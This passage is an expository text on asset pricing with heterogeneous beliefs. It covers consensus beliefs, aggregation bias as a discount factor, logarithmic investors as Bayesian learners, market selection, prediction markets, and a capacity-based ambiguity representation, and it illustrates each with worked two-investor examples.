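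Zimper's reply is correct for an economy in which investors trade at many dates but consume only at the last one. There is then only one sum to divide by, and dividing by it does not change relative prices. But Zimper also claims that the timing of consumption is irrelevant. In *Belief dispersion in the stock market* (2018), Atmaz and Basak obtained a proper consensus belief for every level of risk aversion, and they suggested that this was because their investors care only about wealth at a final date. Zimper rejects that explanation, but the bond at 0.985 supports it, since normalizing fails once A and B also consume today. Norman makes a similar distinction for constant absolute risk aversion, which permits a consensus belief in a one-period market but needs an adjustment in a dynamic one.

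### The discount factor

The table has the numbers needed for Jouini and Napp's repair. After each history, dividing each continuation's m by the sum of m across the continuations gives a proper conditional probability. Multiplying the ratios in the last column along the history gives a separate factor B. In the example, B is 0.985 at the first future date. At the second, it is 0.969 if L came first and 0.971 if H did. The agent then has a genuine belief and the actual endowment, but values consumption at a future date at only B times its usual worth.

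Napp and Jouini (2006), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Asset Pricing in Discrete Time*, describe this factor as predictable, which means that the agent knows its value one date ahead. Its values further ahead are still random, because they depend on how wealth shifts between investors who disagree. A and B have more equal shares of consumption after L than after H, so their disagreement matters more after L and the factor falls faster.

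*Aggregation of Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Jouini and Napp, 2006) applies the same correction to the endowment instead, extending Calvet and colleagues' method to dynamic markets. With constant relative risk aversion, multiplying the endowment at a given date by B^(−1/γ) has the same effect on marginal utility as multiplying the utility of consumption at that date by B. In the example, this raises the endowment by 0.8 per cent at the first future date, and at the second by 1.6 per cent if L came first or 1.5 per cent if H did. Norman calls the dynamic adjustment "nonscalar" because one number is no longer enough. Adjusting the discount factor is easier to interpret because it leaves the endowment, which economists can measure, unchanged.

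In continuous time, the growth rate of B has a simple formula. Jouini, Marin and Napp (2010), in *Discounting and divergence of opinion*, assume that the aggregate endowment grows at an expected rate μ with volatility σ. The random part of growth comes from a Brownian motion W, whose change over a short time dt has mean zero and variance dt. Investor i thinks that the expected growth rate is μ + σδ_i, so δ_i measures optimism in units of volatility. Let M_i be the probability that i gives to the history so far, relative to the probability under the reference belief. It follows

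dM_i = δ_i M_i dW.

When growth is surprisingly high, M_i rises for optimists and falls for pessimists. It has no dt term, so it does not drift up or down on average, as a martingale should not. The consensus characteristic is the same power mean as before:

m = [Σ_i a_i M_i^η]^(1/η).

To find how m drifts, we need Itô's lemma. It says that a curved function of a randomly moving quantity drifts even if the quantity itself does not, by half the function's second derivative times the variance of the movement. Applied to M_i^η, it gives

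d(M_i^η)/M_i^η = ½η(η − 1)δ_i² dt + ηδ_i dW.

If η is below 1, the power function is concave and the drift is negative. The average over investors gives investor i a weight τ_i equal to a_i M_i^η divided by the sum of these terms over all investors. This weight is investor i's current share of both consumption and the group's risk tolerance. The sum inside the brackets has a proportional drift of ½η(η − 1)Σ_i τ_i δ_i² and a random part of ηδ̄ dW, where δ̄ is the weighted average of the δ_i.

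Finally, raising this sum to the power 1/η divides both parts by η, and the curvature of the power adds a drift of ½(1 − η)δ̄². Collecting terms gives

dm/m = ½(η − 1)[Σ_i τ_i δ_i² − δ̄²] dt + δ̄ dW.

The expression in brackets is the variance of beliefs across investors, weighted by risk tolerance. The random part is exactly what an investor with optimism δ̄ would have, so it defines the consensus belief. What remains is the discount factor, which grows at the rate

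½(η − 1) × variance of beliefs.

Jouini (2008) gives it in this form in *Discount rates*, while the 2010 article writes it as a rate of decline with the opposite sign. If investors also differ in impatience, the agent's ordinary impatience is a weighted average of theirs, and the disagreement term is added to this average.

Suppose two investors have equal shares of consumption and their δ_i are 0.2 and −0.2. With volatility of 3.6 per cent a year, a figure that Jouini and colleagues use in their illustrations, one investor expects growth 0.72 percentage points above μ and the other expects it 0.72 points below. The variance of the δ_i is 0.04. If η = 1/2, the discount factor grows at ½ × (−½) × 0.04, or −1 per cent a year, so the representative agent is impatient even if neither investor is. If η = 2, the factor grows at 2 per cent a year, and the agent values future consumption more than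 present.

Jouini and colleagues compare this effect to an added future risk. They cite an earlier result that, with these utilities, the chance to invest in a risky asset raises total saving if η is above 1 and lowers it if η is below 1. Disagreement can be thought of as a similar chance to bet. Both investors expect to gain from betting against each other, and so to be better off later. When η is below 1, this makes them want to consume more now, and they place a lower value on a bond that pays in the future.

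The bias weakens as one investor wins more of the bets. If one of the two has three quarters of consumption, the variance is 0.03 and the discount factor falls by 0.75 per cent a year. But with disagreement of this size, wealth takes a long time to become so unequal. If μ is the true growth rate and η = 1/2, a one-standard-deviation run of luck over a century would leave one investor with 88 per cent of consumption, and the discount factor would still fall by 0.4 per cent a year.

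## The logarithmic consensus as a Bayesian learner

With logarithmic utility, the consensus belief is a proper probability at every date, so the representative agent needs no extra discount factor. The belief still changes over time, because each round of bets moves wealth between investors. These changes follow Bayes's rule, even if no investor revises an opinion.

### Wealth shares as probabilities

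Suppose investors trade claims on next period's state, one of the states occurs, and they trade again. Investor i has a share w_i of the market's wealth and spends a fraction p_i(s) of his or her savings on claims on s. This buys a fraction w_i p_i(s)/π(s) of all such claims. If s occurs, no other claims pay anything, so the fraction becomes i's new share of wealth:

new w_i = w_i p_i(s)/π(s).

(Wealth here includes the market value of future endowments.)

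We can treat w_i as the probability that investor i's opinion is the correct one. Then p_i(s) is the probability of s if i is right, π(s) is the overall probability of s, and Bayes's rule gives the same formula for the revised probability that i is right. The next consensus belief averages the investors' opinions using these revised weights, as a Bayesian would. Blume and Easley (2006) write in *The Market Organism* that "the market is a Bayesian learner."

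Let A and B start with wealth shares of 1/3 and 2/3. In each period, either L or H occurs. Both investors keep their usual probabilities and regard the periods as independent.

| | A's share | B's share | Consensus probability of H next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.667 |
| After H | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0.6875 |
| After L | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.625 |

B has bet on H, so B gains if H occurs. The consensus probability of H starts at 2/3 and moves to 0.6875 if H occurs and 0.625 if it does not. Under the consensus belief, its expected value next period is (2/3)(0.6875) + (1/3)(0.625) = 0.667. The expected change is zero, so the consensus characteristic is a martingale, which it is not under other utilities.

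He and Shi (2016), in *A Binomial Model of Asset and Option Pricing with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, show that wealth shares have the same property, and so call the consensus a "fair" belief. Under the consensus, A's expected share next period is still 1/3. Under A's own belief it is 3/8, and B likewise expects B's share to rise from 2/3 to 11/16. This fairness follows from the algebra and does not depend on whether the consensus is accurate. If the true probability of H is 1/2, A's share rises to 3/8 on average.

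The exact match with Bayes's rule requires logarithmic utility. If A and B both had γ = 2, an H would reduce A's consumption relative to B's by 18 per cent instead of a third. The investors must also be equally patient. A logarithmic investor saves a constant fraction of wealth, so if A saved 96 per cent each period and B 95 per cent, this difference alone would raise A's wealth relative to B's by about one per cent every period. Markets must also be complete in every period, because investors who cannot bet on a state do not gain by being right about it or lose by being wrong.

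The consensus also contradicts A and B's shared belief that outcomes in different periods are independent. Under the consensus, H becomes more likely after an H, so the probability of two in a row is 0.458, whereas independence would make it 0.444. This is because the representative agent is unsure whether A or B is right, and each outcome is evidence about that.

### What the starting weights do

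The initial distribution of wealth acts as the prior, though nobody chose it for that purpose. Blume and Easley call it arbitrary and see no reason why the first consensus should be correct. If A had started with 2/3 of the wealth, the initial consensus probability of H would have been 0.583. Because A's and B's opinions are the only ones in the market, the consensus stays between 1/2 and 3/4 whatever the outcomes.

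A bad starting distribution can do only limited harm. The consensus probability of any sequence of outcomes is the average of the investors' probabilities for that sequence, weighted by their starting wealth. It is therefore at least a third of A's probability and at least two thirds of B's, however long the sequence. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) states this in terms of log loss, the sum of ln(1/p) over all periods, where p is the probability assigned to what happened. The consensus's log loss exceeds investor i's by at most ln(1/w_i), which is 1.10 for A and 0.41 for B.

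This bound applies to the total shortfall, so the average shortfall per period shrinks towards zero, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. But the shortfall is measured against the best investor in the market, so the consensus can still predict badly if every investor is badly wrong.

### Who ends up with the wealth

Suppose now that each state s has a fixed true probability ρ(s) in every period. In the long run, wealth goes to the investor whose belief has the lowest relative entropy,

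Σ_s ρ(s) ln[ρ(s)/p_i(s)].

This is zero for a correct belief and positive for any other. It is also the average rate at which a correct investor's wealth would outgrow i's.

In the earlier case, the true probability of H is 5/8, halfway between A's belief and B's. A's relative entropy is 0.032 and B's is 0.038, because B's error is proportionally larger for L, the less likely state. A therefore ends up with all the wealth, and the consensus probability of H moves from 0.667 to A's belief of 1/2. Selection has made the consensus worse, since 0.667 was much closer to the truth. B would end up with all the wealth only if the true probability were above 0.631.

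Selection can also be extremely slow. Each H cuts A's wealth relative to B's by a third, and each L doubles it. A's average advantage is tiny by comparison, at 0.65 per cent per period. After 1,000 periods, B would still be richer in about 36 per cent of cases. Selection is much faster when one investor's belief is clearly better. If B's belief were correct, A's wealth relative to B's would halve about every five periods.

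Selection does not depend on logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, show that in complete markets, only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives. *The Market Organism* combines the two in a survival index, which is the logarithm of an investor's discount factor minus the relative entropy of the investor's belief. Anyone whose index is below the market's highest eventually vanishes. With a true probability of 5/8, B would beat A if B's discount factor were 0.96 and A's 0.95, so a small difference in patience can outweigh a difference in accuracy. These results assume that the aggregate endowment stays within fixed bounds and that marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

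Earlier work had given logarithmic utility more importance. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) describes a 1992 result by Blume and Easley for investors who all follow the same savings rule. Investors who maximize expected logarithmic wealth eventually own everything, but if there are no such investors, the richest need not be those with the most accurate predictions. In the later results, investors choose how much to save, and their attitudes to risk no longer affect whether they survive.

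The theory has some gaps. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, on when an investor vanishes if discount factors differ and investors learn. Incomplete markets are a bigger problem, because an excessively optimistic investor may save so much that he or she comes to dominate the market despite being wrong. And if two investors have the same survival index, as A and B would if the true probability were 0.631, neither vanishes and the consensus keeps moving between their opinions.

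### When investors learn from prices

A and B's errors would cancel if both investors kept enough wealth, but selection eliminates one of the investors. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) shows that the errors can keep cancelling if investors pay some attention to the market. In its model, an investor's belief is an average of a fixed personal opinion and the current consensus, with constant weights.

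In the paper's main example, the true probability of a state is 0.5, and two logarithmic investors have personal opinions of 0.4 and 0.7. If neither gave any weight to the consensus, the first would end up with nearly all the wealth and the consensus would approach 0.4. If both instead put a weight of 80 per cent on the consensus, both survive. When the first investor owns nearly everything, the consensus is close to 0.4 and the second investor's belief is about 0.46, which is closer to the truth, so the second investor gains wealth. When the second owns nearly everything, the consensus is close to 0.7 and the first investor's belief is about 0.64, so the first gains wealth. In a simulation of 4,000 periods, the consensus stays closer to the truth than either opinion. The same mechanism would let both A and B survive if the true probability of H were 5/8.

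The result holds only if both investors give the consensus enough weight. If the second gives it only 10 per cent, that investor vanishes as before. If the second gives it 80 per cent but the first ignores it, both survive, but the consensus is no more accurate in the long run than the first investor's opinion. Giving weight to the consensus also doesn't help if all the personal opinions err in the same direction, or if somebody already knows the truth.

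Dindo and Massari prove that if investors with opposite errors put almost all their weight on the consensus, it becomes almost exactly right. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. The consensus may take a very long time to become this accurate, because investors who nearly agree hardly bet against each other. The investors also cannot put all their weight on the consensus, because if everyone did, nothing would determine what it was.

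### A market with every possible opinion

*Sentiment and Speculation in a Market with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Martin and Papadimitriou, 2022) replaces A and B with a continuum of logarithmic investors. Each period brings either good news or bad news. Investor h always assigns probability h to good news, and in the main examples h is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Investors start with equal wealth and care only about their wealth at a final date. The riskless interest rate is zero.

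After m pieces of good news in t periods, the consensus probability of good news is (m + 1)/(t + 2). A single Bayesian who initially considered every value of h equally likely would reach the same probability. After one piece of good news in four periods, the consensus is 1/3, and investors with h = 1/4, whose opinion matches the observed frequency, have gained the most. Investors who are only slightly wrong lose influence slowly. If the true probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, investors with h = 1/2 take more than 34 periods to lose half of their share of wealth.

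Shifts in wealth can have a large effect on prices even when large shifts are unlikely. Suppose the only risky asset is a bond that matures in 50 periods. It pays $100 unless all 50 pieces of news are bad, in which case it pays $30. The median investor, with h = 1/2, puts the chance of default below one in 10^15. This investor's opinion is also the consensus for the first period, and if everybody shared it permanently, the bond would cost almost exactly $100, but it costs $95.63. Averaged over all investors, the probability of default is 1/51, and nearly all of this comes from the most pessimistic tenth of them. Default would also leave investors with less than a third of what they would otherwise consume, so per unit of probability they pay more than three times as much for a dollar in default as for a dollar without it.

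Many investors trade against their own view of what the bond is worth. An investor with h = 1/4 thinks the probability of default is less than one in a million but still sells the bond short at $95.63. This investor thinks bad news next period has a probability of 3/4, and it would leave pessimists with more of the wealth and lower the price to $91.62. The investor therefore expects an average price of $93.71 next period. If more bad news follows, the investor will switch to buying. More than 40 per cent of investors start with a position opposite to the one they would choose if they had to hold it to maturity.

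Martin and Papadimitriou (2019), in the draft *Sentiment and speculation in a market with heterogeneous beliefs*, imagine an econometrician who watches many such bonds in a world where the median investor is right. The price rises to $100 half the time and falls to $91.62 the other half, so $95.63 looks reasonable from one period to the next. But the bonds almost never default, and the econometrician would eventually wonder why they were so cheap.

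Disagreement can even create volatility where there would otherwise be none. In another example, an asset pays 2 if good news arrives in an odd number of the three periods, and 2/3 if the number is even. If everybody thought good news had probability 1/2, the price would stay at 1 until the last period, because earlier news would not change the odds. With the full range of opinions, the price moves to 1.20 or 0.86 after the first period.

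For a more realistic version, Martin and Papadimitriou let news arrive continuously and set the volatility of the asset's underlying payoff at 12 per cent a year. They then choose the amount of disagreement to match volatility in the options market:

| Implied volatility, per cent a year | Data | Model, normal disagreement | Model, crisis disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month ahead | 18.6 | 18.6 | 70.5 |
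| One year ahead | 18.1 | 18.2 | 58.8 |
| Two years ahead | 17.9 | 17.7 | 50.9 |

In late November 2008, a related measure of volatility reached 74.1 per cent at one month and 45.9 per cent at one year, so the crisis column has roughly the right shape. The match in the normal column is less impressive than it looks, because the amount of disagreement was chosen with these figures in view. The model does worse on the average expected excess return, which is less closely related to those figures. It gives 1.8 per cent a year over ten years, while surveys find 3.6 per cent.

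Every investor in this model likes being able to speculate, because they expect to win, but thinks speculation is bad for investors as a group, because they expect most of the others to lose. At the normal level of disagreement, the model's formulas imply that the median investor values the chance to speculate at about 4 per cent of their wealth. Every investor, whatever their own opinion, puts the effect on all investors together at a loss of 16 per cent.

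### Betting markets

In 1956 John Kelly worked out what fraction of one's wealth to stake on a favorable bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many bets. As Beygelzimer and colleagues explain, this is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. If a contract that pays 1 when H occurs costs 2/3, a Kelly bettor with B's belief stakes (3/4 − 2/3)/(1 − 2/3), or a quarter of their wealth, on H, and one with A's belief stakes a quarter of their wealth against it. As shares of total wealth, B's stake is 1/6 and A's is 1/12, which is the same side bet they made in the original two-state economy.

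The price in a prediction market of Kelly bettors is therefore the usual wealth-weighted average of their beliefs. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz discuss this average in a 2006 paper on whether prediction-market prices can be read as probabilities.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with random, fixed beliefs about an event whose true probability was 1/2. Over 150 periods, the price closely tracked the fraction of past periods in which the event had occurred. Real gamblers often stake less than the Kelly amount to reduce their risk, so they also simulated bettors who staked only a fifth of it. This is equivalent to full Kelly betting with a belief that puts 80 per cent of the weight on the market price, which is Dindo and Massari's rule. The price became more volatile and less accurate. This is consistent with Dindo and Massari's paper, because among 100 random opinions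 there is usually one very close to the truth, and then there is little to gain from keeping the other bettors in the market.

It is usually sensible for a bettor to give the crowd's opinion some weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the simple average of all predictions beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

In 2006, Charles Manski examined a contrary case in which traders are risk-neutral and have fixed budgets. Traders who think the event more likely than its price spend their whole budget betting on it, and those who think it less likely spend theirs betting against it. For the bets to match, the fraction of the money bet on the event must equal its price. A price of 2/3 then means only that traders with two thirds of the money put the event's probability above 2/3. The average opinion, weighted by budget, could be anywhere from 0.44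 to 0.89. If A and B bet this way with budgets of 1/3 and 2/3, the price of H is 2/3, as it is with logarithmic utility. But if B's probability rose from 0.75 to 0.95, the price would not move, whereas the logarithmic consensus would rise to 0.80.

Pennock and Wellman describe an older version of the same problem, Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale's 1959 model of racetrack bettors who maximize their expected winnings within a budget. If there are two bettors with equal budgets, the odds reflect only the less certain bettor's opinion, which Eisenberg and Gale called pathological. Pennock and Wellman blame the arbitrary budgets. But Kelly bettors also have limited wealth, so risk neutrality seems at least as much to blame. It makes people stake everything on even the smallest difference of opinion.

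Pennock and Wellman's bettors have constant absolute risk aversion. Their wealth doesn't affect the geometric mean that sets the price, so past results don't affect it either. The table compares the price of a contract on H when A and B start with 1/3 and 2/3 of the wealth and bet repeatedly. In the second row, they are equally tolerant of risk. In the third, they stake everything they own on each bet.

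| Type of bettor | Price at the start | After H | After L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (Kelly) | 0.667 | 0.6875 | 0.625 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When two bettors are risk-neutral, the price overreacts because a single outcome bankrupts one of them and leaves the other to set the price. When they have constant absolute risk aversion, the price does not react to outcomes as long as both can pay their debts.

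Statisticians who combine expert opinions have to decide how much weight to give each one, and usually do so arbitrarily. Pennock and Wellman count it as an advantage that their formula takes the weights from the bettors' tolerance for risk, which they interpret as a kind of confidence. But confidence is a poor substitute for a track record, because a bold bettor who has lost almost every bet still has as much influence on the price as before, while a Kelly bettor with the same record would have very little.

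## Replacing the consensus belief with aversion to ambiguity

When γ = 1/2, the consensus characteristic m for A and B sums to 1.030, whereas a probability would sum to 1. Norman keeps the endowment and the discount factor unchanged and gives the representative agent a belief that is weaker than a probability. The agent's aversion to unknown odds accounts for the excess. The proposal appeared online in December 2025 and seems not to have received a published reply yet.

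### Capacities and the worst case

Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on a fair coin than on either color, a preference economists call aversion to ambiguity. No probabilities can explain this preference, because one of the two colors must have a probability of at least 1/2. It makes sense if people give each color a weight of, say, 0.4 and leave the remaining 0.2 unassigned.

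A capacity ν allows such weights. It gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, and it never gives an event less than it gives any part of that event. Unlike a probability, it need not be additive. It is convex if

ν(E ∪ F) + ν(E ∩ F) ≥ ν(E) + ν(F)

for any two events E and F. If L and H are the only states, this means that ν(L) + ν(H) is at most 1. The core of a capacity is the set of probabilities that give every event at least as much as the capacity does. If ν(L) = 0.3 and ν(H) = 0.6, the core contains every belief that puts the probability of H between 0.6 and 0.7.

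In 1989 David Schmeidler proposed a way to rank consumption plans with a capacity, known as Choquet expected utility. The better state gets only its own capacity, and the worse state gets the rest:

V = [1 − ν(H)]u(c(L)) + ν(H)u(c(H)) if c(H) ≥ c(L),

V = ν(L)u(c(L)) + [1 − ν(L)]u(c(H)) if c(L) ≥ c(H).

A risk-neutral agent with the capacity above values a plan that pays 1 in L and 3 in H at 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, and the reverse plan at 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. These are the lowest expected values that any probability in the core gives to the two plans. With any convex capacity, the agent likewise judges each plan by the probability in the core that is worst for that plan. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that an additive capacity gives ordinary expected utility.

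### Why the agent accepts a range of prices

Suppose this agent owns the same amount in both states and can trade a share that pays 1 in L and 3 in H, while a bond that pays 1 in both states costs 1. Buying a little of the share makes H the better state, so the agent uses a probability of 0.6 for H and values the share at 2.2. Selling it short makes L the better state, so the agent uses 0.7 and expects to owe 2.4. At any price between 2.2 and 2.4, the agent does not trade. Dow and Werlang, in *Uncertainty Aversion and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, showed that aversion to ambiguity produces such a range of prices. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer in the same position would choose not to trade at only one price.

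Billot, Mukerji and Tallon (2019), in *Market Allocations under Ambiguity*, trace the gap to a kink in the agent's indifference curves where consumption is the same in every state. An agent who already has more in H uses 0.6 for both small purchases and small sales, so the gap disappears. Risk aversion does not cause the gap, because its effect on the price an investor will pay vanishes as the trade gets smaller.

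Whole markets can have the same gap. If all investors share a convex capacity and the aggregate endowment is the same in every state, any prices proportional to a probability in the capacity's core are equilibrium prices, and every investor is fully insured. Norman takes this result from Dana's *Ambiguity, uncertainty aversion and equilibrium welfare* (2004).

### Norman's conditions and theorem

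Norman imagines an economy in which the original investors share a capacity and the aggregate endowment is unchanged, although the economist may redistribute it. Prices and trades must be the same as in the original economy. Each investor's original marginal valuation of each claim must also lie within the range that the core allows. If c_i° is what investor i consumes in every state of the imagined economy, then for every i and s the core must contain some π with

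p_i(s)u_i′(c_i(s)) = π(s)u_i′(c_i°).

Calvet and colleagues required one π to satisfy this equation in every state. Here a different member of the core can satisfy it in each state. Many capacities meet both conditions, so Norman chooses the one closest to the probability proportional to state prices. This keeps the agent as near as possible to expected utility.

The theorem is that exactly one convex capacity meets these conditions if there is no aggregate risk. Investors can have different utility functions, and their risk tolerances need not have a common slope.

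Such a capacity exists because the most cautious one, which gives zero to every event except the certain one, meets the conditions. Its core contains all probabilities, including the one proportional to prices. If Negishi's planner divides the endowment using the original weights 1/λ_i, every investor's valuation of a claim on s implies the same π(s), which is the unnormalized weight m(s). The total endowment is the same in every state, so some investor consumes at least c_i° in state s. That investor's own probability for s must be at least m(s), so m(s) is below one. The economist can then shrink the capacity's core as far as the conditions allow.

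The stopping point is unique because, if two different capacities passed and were equally close to the target, their average would also pass and be closer.

*Optimal risk-sharing rules and equilibria with Choquet-expected-utility* (Chateauneuf, Dana and Tallon, 2000) shows that when investors share a convex capacity, the efficient allocations are the same as when they share a probability. Negishi's method therefore still produces a representative agent, with the planner's usual utility function, the actual endowment and the new capacity.

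### The capacity for A and B

Norman's worked example uses the beliefs and endowments of A and B, with γ = 1/2. A claim on H costs 1.931 times as much as a claim on L. The normalized belief, which is proportional to prices, is 0.341 for L and 0.659 for H. This belief would preserve the original valuations only if the endowment shrank by almost 6 per cent.

With the actual endowment, the planner gives A 0.326 and B 0.674 in both states. Both investors' valuations then require the unnormalized weights 0.351 for L and 0.679 for H. No single probability can match these weights, because they sum to 1.030. But a core in which the probability of H runs from 0.649 to 0.679 can supply both, because L has probability 0.351 at the lower end and H has probability 0.679 at the upper end.

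The capacity is therefore 0.321 for L and 0.649 for H. Each number is one minus the unnormalized weight m on the opposite state. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table:

| γ | ν(L) | ν(H) | Probability of H in the core | Price ratios the agent accepts | Actual price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.321 | 0.649 | 0.649 to 0.679 | 1.85 to 2.11 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2 | 2 |
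| 2 | 0.323 | 0.662 | 0.662 to 0.677 | 1.96 to 2.09 | 2.05 |

When γ = 2, m sums to less than one, so it is a convex capacity and the agent can use it unchanged. In both cases the width of the core equals the distance of m's sum from one. It seems more accurate to say that the aggregation bias has become the agent's ambiguity than to say, as Norman does, that no bias arises with an ambiguity-averse agent.

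This also qualifies the claim that disagreement makes the economy averse to ambiguity. When γ = 1, A and B disagree just as much, but the agent has an ordinary belief. Even when γ = 1/2, the core is only 3 percentage points wide, although the investors' beliefs are 25 points apart. A core running from A's 1/2 to B's 3/4, which might seem to represent their disagreement more naturally, would also pass the tests on prices and valuations. Norman excludes it only because it is further from expected utility than necessary. An agent with that core would accept any price ratio from 1 to 3.

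Aversion to ambiguity is built into the method. An agent who judged each plan by the most favorable probability in the core would value a small purchase of H at 0.679 and a small sale at 0.649, and so would want to trade at the actual prices.

Keeping the trades the same can require odd, even negative, endowments. A sells 0.341 units in L and buys 0.177 in H, so A must start the imagined economy with about 0.67 in L and 0.15 in H to end up with 0.326 in each. If A and B swapped beliefs, A would buy 0.59 units in H but must end up with only 0.39, so A would have to start with −0.20. Norman correctly replies that negative endowments make no difference to the representative agent, who owns the total, but A would then owe consumption in H before trading begins in the imagined economy.

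### What the agent predicts

An ordinary representative agent's belief, utility and endowment together determine the price ratio. Norman's agent is content with any ratio from 1.85 to 2.11, so an economist has to take the actual ratio, 1.93, from the original equilibrium. According to Norman, allowing a range of ratios makes aggregation possible without altering the endowment.

The looseness is more troublesome when the endowment changes. Suppose B's endowment in H is one per cent higher or lower than before. The representative agents in this table keep the beliefs or capacity fitted to the original economy with γ = 1/2:

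| Endowment in H | Price ratio in A and B's market | With Norman's capacity | With the normalized belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.94 | 2.12 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.93 | 1.85 to 2.11 | 1.93 |
| 1.01 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.92 |

When H has slightly more than L, the agent judges every small trade by the lowest probability of H in the core, and it switches to the highest when H has slightly less. The actual market barely reacts in either case. Dividing m by its sum gives much better forecasts.

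Billot and colleagues report the general version of this result. If the aggregate endowment differs across all states, an economy with a shared convex capacity has the same equilibria as one in which everybody holds one particular probability from the core, so the capacity cannot represent the bias. This case is not unusual, since Rigotti and Shannon (2012) show in *Sharing risk and ambiguity* that determinate prices are the normal outcome in common models of ambiguity.

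Capacities are also unwieldy when there are many states. With ten states, specifying a belief takes nine numbers, but specifying a capacity can take 1,022, one for each event except the impossible event and the certain event.

### Investing away the aggregate risk

To answer the problem of aggregate risk, Norman relies on Mandler (2013), *Endogenous indeterminacy and volatility of asset prices under ambiguity*. Mandler adds an earlier period in which investors can give up consumption to raise output in the bad state, L. Investors with the capacity from the example give L a probability of 0.351 while total output is lower in L than in H, and 0.321 once it is higher. The expected return on further investment therefore drops by about 9 per cent when the two totals become equal. For a range of costs and preferences, investors stop exactly there, so equal totals are no longer a coincidence.

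Norman extends the theorem by adding such an investment stage to the imagined economy. If the shared capacity reflects enough caution, investors remove all the aggregate risk before they trade claims on L and H, and the earlier argument then applies to their trading. The extension doesn't require the original economy to remove its own aggregate risk.

But the extension makes the capacity reflect aggregate risk as well as disagreement. In the earlier case, logarithmic investors all give H a probability of 2/3 and the totals are 1 in L and 2 in H, so the two claims cost the same. In the imagined economy, investment raises the total in L to 2. With equal totals and equal prices, the core must include a probability of 1/2, and preserving everyone's marginal valuations requires it to run at least from 1/3 to 2/3. The representative agent is therefore strongly averse to ambiguity even though the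 investors all agree. Calvet and colleagues required aggregation to preserve a shared belief in order to rule out results like this.

Equal totals are also fragile. Mandler shows that if output from the investment is even slightly random, the totals almost never match, and prices jump depending on which state has the larger total. The variance of prices does not shrink to zero as the randomness does. Mandler suggests this may explain why asset prices are so volatile. It is a drawback for aggregation, because the expected-utility investors whom the agent represents would react only slightly to slight randomness. Mandler adds that any investor, however small, could gain by destroying a little of their own endowment to move prices. This undermines the assumption that investors in the imagined economy take prices as given.

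### Aversion without a kink

The construction also depends on the model of ambiguity. It works for maxmin expected utility, in which Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler let the agent consider any closed, convex set of probabilities, whether or not the set is the core of a capacity. It fails for the smooth model, which is popular in finance. In that model, the agent computes expected utility under each of several probability distributions, applies a concave function φ to the results and averages them. Near full insurance, all the distributions give almost the same expected utility, so φ has almost no effect on small trades. The agent therefore values these trades with a single average probability and accepts only one price ratio. Norman concedes that aggregation in the smooth model would need a quite different mechanism.

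*Sharing Model Uncertainty* (Hara, Mukerji and colleagues, 2025) constructs a representative agent with smooth preferences for consumers who are themselves averse to ambiguity. The consumers differ in how averse they are, but the paper deliberately assumes that they agree on how likely each model is. A smooth representative exists when the consumers' risk tolerances are linear in consumption with a common slope, the same condition that lets belief separate from risk attitude. The representative's aversion comes from the consumers' own aversion, not from disagreement about probabilities.

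Experiments on individuals give mixed evidence on which model is better. Billot and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which people divided a budget among three securities, two of them with unknown odds. Some people tended to hold equal amounts of those two even when their prices differed, as a kinked model predicts, while others behaved more as expected utility or a smooth model predicts. In a 2018 experiment designed to separate the two kinds of model, the choices of ambiguity-averse subjects were closer to the smooth model's predictions.

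## What the consensus belief implies for returns and interest rates

Economists often test a representative-agent model by comparing its predictions with decades of returns on stocks and government debt. They usually assume that the agent's belief is correct. If investors disagree, the agent holds their consensus belief. That belief may be wrong, in which case average returns reflect the agent's mistakes as well as compensation for risk.

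### Adding the agent's mistake to the usual formulas

In the continuous-time economy, the aggregate endowment grows at a true expected rate μ with volatility σ. All investors have the same constant relative risk aversion γ. Under the consensus belief, expected growth is μ + σδ̄, so the belief is pessimistic if δ̄ is negative.

Consider an asset whose return has volatility σ_S and rises and falls with consumption growth. The agent dislikes it because it does badly when consumption is already low, and so requires an expected return of γσσ_S above the riskless rate. But this is the return as the agent calculates it. If the agent misjudges growth by σδ̄, it also misjudges the asset's return by σ_Sδ̄. An outside observer who knows the true probabilities therefore sees

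expected excess return = γσσ_S − σ_Sδ̄.

A pessimistic agent pays too little for the asset, which then does better on average than the agent expected.

The riskless rate also depends on the consensus:

riskless rate = impatience + γ(μ + σδ̄) − ½γ(γ + 1)σ² + ½(1 − 1/γ) × variance of beliefs.

People want to borrow when they are impatient or expect to be richer later, which raises the riskless rate. Uncertainty makes them save, which lowers it. A pessimistic agent expects less growth and so accepts a lower rate. The last term comes from the discount factor that absorbs aggregation bias. It is positive when γ is above 1, so disagreement then raises the rate.

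With logarithmic utility this last term is zero, and the belief term is the only change from the textbook formulas. Jouini and Napp (2010), in *Unbiased Disagreement in Financial Markets, Waves of Pessimism and the Risk-Return Tradeoff*, derive this case for two investors, where δ̄ is the wealth-weighted average of the investors' errors. In an earlier working paper, they find that this average often gives a good estimate of how disagreement affects the reward for risk under other utilities too.

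To illustrate the belief term, suppose A and B both have logarithmic utility, B owns two units in H instead of one, and the riskless rate is zero. The observer gives H a probability of 5/8, the simple average of the probabilities A and B give it.

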